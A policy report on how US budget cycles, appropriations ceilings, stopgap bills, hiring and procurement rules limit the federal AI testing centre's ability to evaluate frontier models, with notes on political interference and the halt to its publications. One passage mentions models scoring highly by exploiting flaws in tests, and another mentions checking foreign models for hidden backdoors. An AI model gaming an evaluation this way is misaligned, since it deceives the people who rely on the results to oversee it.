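# How budget, pay and procurement rules shape government capacity to evaluate frontier AI

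## What does a government need to test a frontier AI model, and how does public money reach the testers?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Governments that run these tests focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on serious risks, such as a model's ability to break into a computer network or help a novice make a chemical weapon. Since 2023, the United States, Britain and the European Union have each set up a public body whose duties include this work.

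All three bodies are government offices that are funded by yearly budgets, hire under civil service rules and buy under purchasing law. Most of those rules are much older than frontier AI models.

### What an evaluation takes

To test hacking skill, evaluators might build a copy of a company network with known weaknesses, give the model access to it and to ordinary hacking tools, and record how far the model gets before a time limit. They would repeat the test many times, because a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. Another kind of test measures "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using the model, by comparing people who attempt a task with its help and people who attempt it without. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the American evaluators, has published a draft guide to uplift tests and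 is taking public comments on it until February 2027.

Work of this sort needs specialists, computing power, access to the model and a secure place to work.

The specialists include AI engineers and experts in the danger being tested, such as hackers, virologists and chemists. They write the tasks and decide what the results mean. Judging results is hard because a model can get a high score by looking up the answer or exploiting a flaw in the test, and someone has to read the record closely enough to notice. The American evaluators' research blog, featured on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, has a post on this problem, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

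Running tests repeatedly takes computing power, and how much of it the evaluator must supply depends on the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone with enough chips can then download and run the model. The American evaluators have tested several such models from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Most leading American models run only on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the evaluator sends in questions and pays for use unless the developer waives the charge.

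For those closed models, access depends on the company. Testers want access before release, while the developer can still fix the problems they find. They also want versions with the safeguards switched off, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. Evaluators limited to the public product can still learn a good deal, but not until after release.

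Testers need a secure place to work because an unreleased model is a valuable trade secret and a good set of test questions about weapons is hazardous, so neither may leak. The computers must also be isolated so that a model told to attack a practice network cannot reach a real one. Tests that draw on classified information also require staff with security clearances and approved rooms.

Having plenty of one input does little to make up for lacking another. For example, an office with many chips but no virologist cannot run a serious biology test.

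### The three public testers

The American body has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration founded it inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report calls the body the US centre. It cannot order a company to hand over a model. According to NIST, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors.

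Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025. It too relies mainly on companies' consent. The British and American bodies have worked together more than once, and NIST lists a joint test they ran on a model before its release.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator, and testing is one part of its job. It is a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, so companies owe it legal duties.

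### One dollar, from request to payment

Suppose a team at the US centre wants a dollar to rent computing time in fiscal year 2028 (1 October 2027 to 30 September 2028).

Work on a federal budget begins about 18 months before the year it covers, according to *The Executive Budget Process* (2025), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. For this dollar, that means the spring of 2026. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which fits it to the department's priorities and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, usually in September. OMB replies with its own figure, a step officials call "passback", and the agency can appeal. The President must then send one combined budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, though Presidents sometimes miss the date.

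A budget request has to be quite specific by the time it reaches Congress, though Congress can still ignore it. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, for example, NIST requests 34 more positions and $16.053 million for artificial intelligence.

Congress sets up and funds programmes through two kinds of law. An authorisation creates or permits a programme and may name a sum for it, but only an appropriation lets the agency commit public money. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to write the US centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing that bill would not by itself give the centre any new money. Congress had already appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026 without such a law in place. The rules of both chambers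 say that an authorisation should come first, and a member can object to an appropriation without one. In practice, an appropriation often implies the authorisation, according to the budget glossary of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and GAO treats that as ordinary.

The US centre is covered by the appropriation for NIST's research account. The fiscal 2026 text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives that account $1,249,239,000 for "necessary expenses" and does not mention the centre. Congress normally puts that level of detail in the written statements that accompany a bill. Agencies tend to follow these statements, although they are not law unless the bill makes them so (Saturno and Lynch, 2023, *The Appropriations Process*). An amount described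 as "up to" a figure is a ceiling, with no guaranteed minimum.

An appropriation gives an agency permission to make commitments, but no cash has moved yet. OMB has to release that permission in portions, a step known as apportionment. OMB usually divides the money by quarter or by project, and it can attach conditions, such as holding back a portion until the agency has taken some action. Apportionment is meant to stop an agency from using up its money too early in the year.

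NIST also writes a spending plan. A flow chart in *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) shows the sequence: the President signs the appropriation, NIST drafts the plan, the Commerce Department and OMB review it, Congress approves it, and the funds go to NIST. These steps can take a large part of the year. Fiscal 2026 began on 1 October 2025, and its appropriation became law early in 2026. The March *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed the spending plan as under review in the executive branch on 27 March. The June *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed it as still under review there on 16 June, with three and a half months of the fiscal year left. In the meantime, NIST had $81.0 million of uncommitted research money that it had carried into the year.

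The dollar counts as used at the next step, obligation, when the government legally commits to pay, for example by signing a contract or hiring someone. Payment, which budget documents call an outlay, comes when the bill is due, which may be in a later year. So a computing contract signed in the last week of September can use up this year's money for work the supplier does in the winter.

### Purpose, amount and time

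An agency may spend an appropriation only for the purpose, up to the amount and within the time that Congress has set. These legal limits apply at every stage of funding.

NIST's research account has a broad purpose, so its managers can generally move money between programmes within it, a practice called reprogramming, although Congress often requires notice first. The Congressional Research Service describes moving money between accounts as forbidden unless a statute allows it. This could matter if NIST needed to build a secure room, because its construction and renovation money sits in a separate account and managers cannot simply use spare research funds for the work. Some of the research account is also closed to reprogramming. In fiscal 2026, Congress had set aside about a third of it, $405 million, for outside projects that it picked by name, and the law bars NIST from using that money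 for anything else.

The Antideficiency Act, the law against overspending, enforces the limit on amount. An official may not commit more than the appropriation, or more than the portion that OMB has released, and may not sign a contract before the appropriation exists. GAO lists the penalties for a knowing and wilful violation as a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both, so a budget officer might prefer to wait for another signature before committing money. The executive branch also generally may not refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated, with limited exceptions.

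Accounts differ most in how long their money lasts. An agency can make new commitments with one-year money only until 30 September. Multi-year money lasts for a longer fixed period, often two years. Both are expiring money. No-year money, marked by the phrase "to remain available until expended", stays available until the agency has spent it. The fiscal 2026 bill contains all three. It gives the Minority Business Development Agency $50 million for one year, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in the same department, $50 million that lasts until 30 September 2027. NIST's research account gets no-year money.

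Once the money expires, the agency can no longer commit it to anything new. For five more years, it can use the balance to pay bills from commitments it made before the expiry date. The Treasury then cancels whatever is left.

NIST's research account does not face that deadline because its funding is no-year money. The $81.0 million that NIST carried into fiscal 2026 would have expired under a one-year appropriation. OMB must still apportion no-year money each fiscal year.

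### Buying, granting and collaborating

Governments commit money in several legal forms, and the form determines which rules apply. GAO's *The Red Book*, the standard treatise on federal spending law, covers grants in one chapter and purchases of goods and services in another.

If the US centre wants a university laboratory to test models for biological risk and deliver the results, it is buying a service for the government's own use. Procurement law then applies, with its rules on open competition, fair pricing and the losing bidders' right to protest. If the centre instead wants to support the laboratory's research into better tests, for the benefit of the whole field, it can give a grant. The government then has less say over the result, and different rules govern how it picks the recipient and checks the spending.

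The two could also work together under a cooperative research and development agreement (a "research agreement"), in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool staff, data or equipment on a joint project. The partner may contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. Because the partner receives no public money, most of the reasons for competitive bidding disappear, and procurement law does not apply. According to NIST, the US centre has signed such an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

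This is convenient for an evaluator, since access to an unreleased model would be hard to put out to tender when only one company has it. Computing power and outside testing are ordinary purchases, so the purchasing rules apply to them in full.

### Three possible limits, and a rival explanation

Budget rules determine when money arrives and how long it lasts. Pay and hiring rules affect whether an office can recruit people AI companies also want. Purchasing rules affect how quickly it can get computing power and outside help. Any of the three might explain why a government evaluator tests fewer models, or tests them less thoroughly, than its remit suggests.

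The explanation might instead be political priority, with the rules a side issue. The US centre's recent history gives this view a good deal of support. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September. No budget, pay or purchasing rule required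 any of this, and Congress could have provided more money in the same bill under the same procedures.

A government that cared a great deal about testing would still have to hire and buy under the same rules. If low priority was the obstacle, more and better tests should follow fairly soon after money and attention arrive. If the rules were the obstacle, the new money should sit uncommitted while posts stay empty and contracts run late.

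## How much does the United States give its AI evaluator, and what does the money buy?

The US centre gets about $10 million a year, an amount that has hardly changed since Congress first funded it. The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024, and the statement accompanying that year's spending law allowed it up to $10 million. For fiscal 2025, Congress funded NIST through a year-long continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate. For fiscal 2026, Congress again allowed the centre up to $10 million, and ABC News still gave that as the annual figure in November 2026.

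Ten million dollars is less than 1% of NIST's research account for fiscal 2026 and about a fortieth of what Congress set aside from that account for outside projects. According to NIST, funding for all its AI work, including the centre, rose from $51.0 million in fiscal 2025 to $56.0 million in fiscal 2026, and the number of positions rose from 81 to 93.

Meanwhile the centre took on more companies while its budget for the year stayed the same. It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

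The centre gets some help that isn't counted in its budget. It leads a federal taskforce on the national security risks of AI, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Their agencies presumably pay them and could call them back.

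### A ceiling inside a floor

In the explanatory statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending bill, Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" of that to expanding the work through the centre. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, a summary of the bill's technology funding, quotes both figures.

The wording protects AI research at NIST from cuts, but not the centre's budget. "No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI and may spend more by taking money from its other laboratory work. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so NIST could give the centre $4 million, spend the other $51 million on other AI research, and comply with both phrases. Because of that maximum, NIST could not easily double the centre's budget in a year when companies released many more models than usual, even though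 its laboratories had $843.9 million in all.

Such statements are not normally law, but according to Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed every agency in the bill to follow this one as well as the act. It also barred agencies from moving money or reorganising except as the bill allowed, and told them to get the committees' approval before cutting or reprogramming any item listed in the statement. Agencies had to submit a spending plan within 45 days of enactment.

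An agency that ignores a committee's instruction can suffer even if the instruction has no legal force, because the same committees write next year's bill. The committees wanted the spending plans before they held hearings on fiscal 2027. A NIST budget officer would probably treat the $10 million as a real limit.

### The fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for another $16.053 million for the centre, the only increase in NIST's request. The administration wanted to cut NIST as a whole from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, although about two-thirds of that cut would come from ending one-off projects that Congress had chosen. Quantum research would lose $29.5 million, biotechnology $20.4 million, and cybersecurity and privacy $4.5 million.

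The administration made the centre the one exception to the cuts, which strongly suggests that it considered the centre important. The cuts could still hurt the centre indirectly, because people who test models for biological and hacking risks may want advice from NIST's biologists and security researchers.

NIST divides the new money into about $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. It would create 34 positions:

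- 14 AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists
- 2 senior specialists in cyber offence, who would test how well models can hack
- 2 "members of technical staff", a job title borrowed from AI companies
- 10 computer scientists, data scientists, physical scientists and IT specialists
- 1 architect of AI standards
- 5 managers, analysts and support staff

None of the job titles includes biology or chemistry, although NIST gives chemical and biological threats as a reason for the increase. The two physical scientists might cover some of this work, or an evaluation scientist could have a biology background. NIST could also buy the expertise through research contracts.

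The 34 positions count as only 25 full-time equivalents (FTE), or person-years of work, because NIST assumes that posts will be vacant for an average of a quarter of the year (a 25% "lapse"). This is a normal allowance for new posts, since few people start on the first day of the fiscal year. It lowers the salary bill from $4.948 million to $3.711 million. Once all 34 people work a full year, NIST will need another $1.237 million, plus benefits, either from a larger budget or by spending less on something else.

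Nineteen of the scientific and technical posts would pay $143,913 a year and ten would pay $169,279, both well below what leading AI companies pay for similar skills.

The full increase breaks down as follows.

| What NIST would buy | $ million | Share of the increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay | 3.711 | 23% |
| Research and development contracts | 2.963 | 18% |
| Other services from outside government | 2.132 | 13% |
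| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.918 | 12% |
| Equipment | 1.833 | 11% |
| Staff benefits | 1.372 | 9% |
| Grants | 0.829 | 5% |
| Goods and services from other federal bodies | 0.579 | 4% |
| Operating and maintaining equipment | 0.336 | 2% |
| Supplies, travel, printing and transport | 0.380 | 2% |
| **Total** | **16.053** | **100%** |

Pay and benefits come to $5.083 million, less than a third of the total. For each FTE, NIST would spend about $203,000 on pay and benefits and another $439,000 on everything else. This makes sense for an office that has to buy computing and outside expertise, but hiring the 34 people would use only part of the new money. NIST would have to place contracts and buy equipment to make use of the rest.

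No line in the breakdown is labelled "computing", so an outsider cannot tell how much of it NIST plans to buy. Chips and servers that NIST owned would probably count as equipment. Rented computing time could come under outside services or under communications and utilities. The communications and utilities line looks large for the phones and electricity of 25 people, so some of it may well be for computing. A contractor might also include computing in the price of a testing job, and another federal body could sell NIST time on its machines. The equipment, outside services, and communications and utilities lines total $5.9 million, but the amount they provide for computing is surely lower because they also cover other expenses.

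Official papers also give slightly different totals for the centre. NIST puts the centre's existing base at $11 million, a little above the ceiling Congress set, and its total with the increase at $27 million. June slides by Gates and Szakal show the centre's funding growing from $11.0 million to $28.0 million.

*Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper by House Science Committee staff for a July hearing, suggests an explanation. It splits the $17.0 million rise in NIST's whole AI budget into $16.053 million for expanding the centre and $0.947 million for "adjustments", which NIST describes as inflationary. If NIST credited all of the adjustment to the centre, the base would rise from $10 million to $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million, and adding $16.053 million would give exactly $27 million. The slides would then have counted the adjustment twice, once in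 the base and once in the increase. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and NIST may instead have been spending about $11 million on the centre. Either way, the centre's budget would grow to roughly two and a half times its present size.

Congress refused the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. In a letter of 21 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including the software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the centre for fiscal 2027. They did not name a figure.

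The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the administration requested. To fund the centre's full increase from that total, NIST would have to make nearly all the cuts to other research that the administration proposed. The separate bill to write the centre into law would authorise $20 million a year, less than the total requested for the centre.

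### What NIST promised in return

If NIST gets the increase, it aims for the centre to publish 8 "rapid testing and evaluation reports of frontier AI models" in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029 to 2031. Without the increase, the centre would publish 4 in each of the first two years and 5 a year after that.

On those figures, the existing $11 million pays for four reports at about $2.8 million each, and $27 million pays for eight at about $3.4 million each. By 2029, each report would cost a little over $2.2 million at either level of funding. NIST therefore expects the number of reports to grow roughly in line with funding once the new staff have settled in. But it was asking for more money, so it had good reason to present funding as the limit on output.

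The cost per report is a crude measure, because the centre does a lot of work it never publishes. In May 2026 it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. Many probably stayed private because they involved unreleased models or sensitive findings. An evaluation may be anything from a quick check to months of work, so the count is a poor guide to how thorough the testing was. Still, the centre ran dozens of tests on about $10 million a year.

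### Leadership turnover and the halt in publication

The centre's public role shrank within months of the administration's request to expand it. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and Chris Fall took over. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to a senior Commerce official quoted by the news site The Information.

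On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security directing the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The three also decide how capable a model must be to fall under the process, and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Companies may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, down from a reported 90 days in an earlier draft.

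A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account. The instruction came amid worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given one such model, Mythos, only to selected organisations so that they could look for security flaws. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

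The pause applied to the centre's public model reports in general, but the reasonable argument for secrecy covers only the dangerous details. For example, a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker choose a model and a method.

In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its findings "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that some findings might have to stay private. He also pointed to the centre's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which could help businesses decide whether to adopt those models. This example is awkward for the White House, because the administration cited the study of Chinese models in its own budget request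 as a reason to expand the centre.

Fall resigned in July after about three months as director (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). The Senate had confirmed Raman only in May. He was still doing both jobs in November, and the centre was still not publishing.

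By then the centre had grown closer to the White House. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official defended the plan, saying coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. The former officials who spoke to ABC News in November described the reporting line as informal.

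Critics told ABC News that the arrangement could politicise judgements on matters such as bioweapons and cybersecurity, and that the White House might soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. Defenders replied that being closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

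Both sides could be right, since an office close to the White House may find it easier to get a larger budget but harder to publish an unwelcome result. The critics' worry is hard to check because secrecy keeps outsiders from comparing the testers' findings with the government's response. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project.

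### Whether money was the limit

The Journal reports that the centre stopped publishing because officials told it to. A lack of money does not explain the halt, because the centre's annual allocation was still $10 million afterwards and NIST had expected to publish four reports in 2027 with the same amount.

A new budget policy on publishing research seems unlikely to have caused the pause. In its fiscal 2027 request, NIST says it will follow guidance against using federal funds to publish research, unless a statute requires the publication or an agency approves it in advance. NIST presents this as a way to save money on academic journals, but the centre's DeepSeek evaluations are on NIST's own website. The pause also began almost four months before fiscal 2027.

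It is harder to say whether money limits the testing itself. A staff of this size cannot examine every important model in depth, and 34 more people would surely help. But NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI in fiscal 2025. Those figures cover all its AI work, so the centre may have spent its full share, but they are a reason to doubt that a larger appropriation would immediately lead to more tests.

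The June order also makes the centre's budget a less complete measure of US spending on AI evaluation. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA now have testing duties too, and outsiders cannot see what they spend on a classified process. Involving more agencies does not necessarily add capacity. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget.

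The centre can have political support in some respects and lack it in others. The administration asked Congress to give it two and a half times the money and, about two months later, told it to stop publishing. If Congress grants the increase while the pause continues, NIST's own performance measure will be of little use because it counts only published reports. The centre could score zero in 2027 even if it tested 30 models.

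## What does the yearly budget cycle do to an evaluation programme?

In June 2026, NIST was using fiscal 2026 money, waiting for Congress to settle fiscal 2027 and preparing its request for fiscal 2028, as a chart in Szakal's slides for that month shows. The staff preparing the 2028 request had to guess how big the US centre would be in 2027, because Congress had not yet decided whether to grant the requested increase.

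### A lag of about two years

Work on the fiscal 2027 budget would normally have started in spring 2025, before the centre was first renamed. The administration sent its request to Congress in April 2026, and the fiscal year began on 1 October without a regular appropriation for NIST. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds said in November he expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. NIST will also need an approved spending plan. If Congress grants the increase, the centre will probably start using it at least two years after budget planning began.

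AI companies move much faster than the budget cycle. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. A company that kept releasing a major model every three months would launch eight in two years.

That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a budget request does not have to predict which models will come out. NIST requests money for people, contracts and equipment, and its research account is broad enough to cover tests of any new model. The centre took on three more companies in May 2026 without waiting for a new appropriation.

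The lag does more harm when the cost of testing rises. If models begin to work on tasks for days instead of minutes, each attempt uses more computing power. The centre then has to run fewer attempts, test fewer models or find the money elsewhere in NIST until a later budget covers the increase.

### What a stopgap allows

Congress last passed all its regular spending bills on time for fiscal 1997. In most years since, agencies have started the year under a continuing resolution, or stopgap.

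In July, congressional leaders decided to prepare a stopgap funding bill for fiscal 2027 early, because both parties wanted to avoid another long shutdown. The House passed a version on 21 July by 220 votes to 205. The Senate rewrote it and passed it by 90 to 6, and the House accepted the Senate's version on 1 September by 370 to 48. By then the House had passed only three of the 12 regular bills and the Senate committee had reported none (Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). President Trump signed the stopgap the next night (Williams (2026), in *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). It runs until 11 December.

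The stopgap's text, in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, first provides money at the fiscal 2026 "rate for operations", which is roughly last year's funding prorated for the days covered. The stopgap runs from 1 October to 11 December, which is 72 days or about a fifth of the year, so a centre with $10 million a year would have about $2 million. With the full increase, it would have had a little over $5 million for the same period.

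The stopgap bars agencies from using its money to "initiate or resume" any project or activity that had no funding in fiscal 2026. The centre was already testing models that year, so it can continue, even with a model that came out last week. The rule could cause trouble if the centre wanted to do something quite different, such as open its own biology laboratory. NIST's lawyers would have to decide whether that was a new activity or part of the existing one.

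Another section requires agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" that will keep their work going. This discourages expansion even where the bar on new activities does not apply. Agencies may draw money faster than the normal rate to avoid sending staff home, but they must first cut or postpone non-staff administrative costs.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* calls these opening sections standard. Congress then adds exceptions, known as "anomalies", for particular programmes. The Commerce Department got several. The Census Bureau may draw money faster to prepare for the 2030 census, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration may do so to keep its new weather satellites on schedule. The Treasury may pay to host a G7 finance summit "as proposed in the fiscal year 2027 President's Budget", despite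 the bar on new activities.

A similar sentence about NIST could have let the centre start growing in October, but the law doesn't include one. The centre's increase would have cost about $3 million for those 72 days.

The White House sent Congress a 12-page list of exceptions for the next stopgap funding bill on 23 November. It includes $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme, more than $2 billion for fighting wildfires and $2 billion for NASA's return to the moon (Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). The notable requests Rosenberg describes do not include any for the centre. A small programme can easily be left out, because each exception needs someone to argue for it while leaders are trying to agree on a short bill.

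### Where the fiscal 2027 increase stands

The House and Senate have each drafted a bill that covers NIST, but neither has become law. The House committee approved its version in May. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft for the committee's own use, still has a space on its title page for a day in June, but its print date is 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund.

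The House committee would give NIST $445.8 million more than the administration requested, but none of the extra would go to the laboratories.

| NIST funding, $ million | Fiscal 2026 law | 2027 request | 2027 House committee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory research | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings and repairs | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
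| Outside projects chosen by Congress | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| **Total** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |

The House committee restored a $175 million programme for small manufacturers and added $274.6 million of outside projects. It left the laboratories $119 million below their fiscal 2026 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.

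The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields the money would support, but it gives no figure for the centre. Congress put the centre's fiscal 2026 figure in that year's explanatory statement, so any final figure for 2027 would probably appear in the 2027 statement.

The stopgap funds NIST's laboratories at a rate of $843.9 million a year, $118.5 million more than the House committee approved. But NIST would be rash to spend at that rate. When a regular appropriation becomes law, the Treasury charges everything the agency has spent under the stopgap against it. If the House figure became law, NIST would have to make a full year's cut in the remaining months. A careful budget officer would therefore hold back money in the autumn, and new testing contracts are easier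 to postpone than salaries.

Trapnell reports that the administration has suggested a second stopgap lasting until 31 March, while some Democrats want one that ends in February. With the March date, half the fiscal year would pass before the centre could get any of its increase. Congress could also extend the stopgap to the end of September instead of passing a regular bill, as it did for fiscal 2025. The centre would then probably get no increase in 2027 unless Congress wrote one into the stopgap.

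### How much NIST could move on its own

NIST's research account already holds more than enough money to expand the centre, since the full increase would take about 2% of fiscal 2026 laboratory funding. NIST has also coped with a change of similar size, the $13.25 million cut to laboratory research in the fiscal 2026 law. According to Szakal's March slides, NIST would protect its priority fields and spread the loss across the rest.

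The obstacle is permission to exceed the centre's $10 million ceiling. The stopgap keeps the fiscal 2026 "authority and conditions" in force, so NIST would have good reason to treat the ceiling as still binding.

Recent Commerce spending acts have generally required 15 days' notice to both Appropriations Committees before an agency adds more than $500,000 or 10% to an existing programme, whichever is less. For a $10 million programme, the limit is $500,000, which is roughly the yearly pay and benefits of two or three of the people NIST wants to hire.

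The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* defines a "program, project, and activity" as any item with a dollar amount in the act or in the reports that accompany it. This definition applies to a different bill from the one that funds NIST, but under a similar one the centre would count as a programme of its own. If the committees used such a definition, NIST could only weakly argue that the centre is just one part of a larger AI programme and that moving money to it changes nothing Congress cares about.

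NIST has more freedom with money outside the centre's own budget, which made up at least $45 million of its fiscal 2026 funding for AI. It could spend some of that on research into better tests, or on computers that the centre shares with other teams, but it would have to ensure that this was not simply a way round the ceiling.

The committees could also approve a larger move within weeks. They might be reluctant, because NIST would be asking them to settle by letter something that Congress is still debating in a bill. If they refused a request from NIST, that would be fairly good evidence that priorities in Congress were holding the centre back. If NIST never asked, the more likely explanation would be the administration or the caution of its budget officers.

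### The wait after Congress acts

The delay continues after an appropriation is signed. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act covering NIST on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Agencies then had 45 days, until 9 March, to submit a spending plan. NIST's plan was still under review in the executive branch on 16 June, almost five months after the signing.

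NIST could still pay its staff and continue existing projects during the months when officials were reviewing the plan. The delay would have made little difference to the centre in fiscal 2026, because its allowance had not changed.

An increase is much more exposed to delays in the plan. Until the plan is final, managers do not know for certain how much of the new money they will get, and if they hire early, the final plan may not cover the new staff. According to the Senate committee's statement on the health and education bill, the plan also sets "the baseline" against which Congress judges any reprogramming. If NIST's plan works the same way, a late plan also makes it harder to tell which later shifts need approval.

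If Congress passed a regular bill on 31 March 2027 and the review took as long as the fiscal 2026 slides suggest, NIST would have a final plan in late August, with about five weeks of the fiscal year left. The account has no-year money, so the centre would keep any funds it had not committed by 30 September, but it would have lost most of a year in which it could have been testing more models.

Congress requires the plan within 45 days. The rest of the five-month wait comes from how the Commerce Department and OMB run the review. The administration could shorten the wait without a change in the law, at least for a funding increase that it requested itself.

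### When funding stops altogether

If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a stopgap, funding lapses and much of the government shuts down. This happened on 1 October 2025, the first day of fiscal 2026. The lapse lasted 42 days, until the President signed a stopgap on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025).

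The Antideficiency Act requires an agency without funding to suspend work that is not essential. Most of the affected staff go on furlough, which is unpaid leave, while essential staff keep working and are paid later. Work counts as essential mainly if it protects life or property. A tester helping to contain a cyberattack might well qualify, but one designing next year's biology test probably would not.

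Furloughed staff are not allowed to work as volunteers, even to finish a test. Contractors can often continue work that the agency has already funded, as long as no federal employee has to supervise it or open the building.

No-year money stays available during a lapse, so NIST could have used it to keep the testers at work, provided that OMB released it and other projects did not have a better claim to it. Running the centre for 42 days at its usual rate would have cost about $1.2 million, less than 2% of the $81.0 million that NIST had carried into the year.

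A shutdown now could disrupt testing more than one in 2025. Under the June 2026 executive order, testers may get a model up to 30 days before its wider release, but a company has no duty to postpone a launch because they are on furlough. In a 42-day lapse, a model could arrive on the first day and be on public sale before the centre's staff returned to test it. Among the order's other testers, the NSA would be less exposed because its national security work has a stronger claim to continue, which is one practical advantage of giving it part of the testing.

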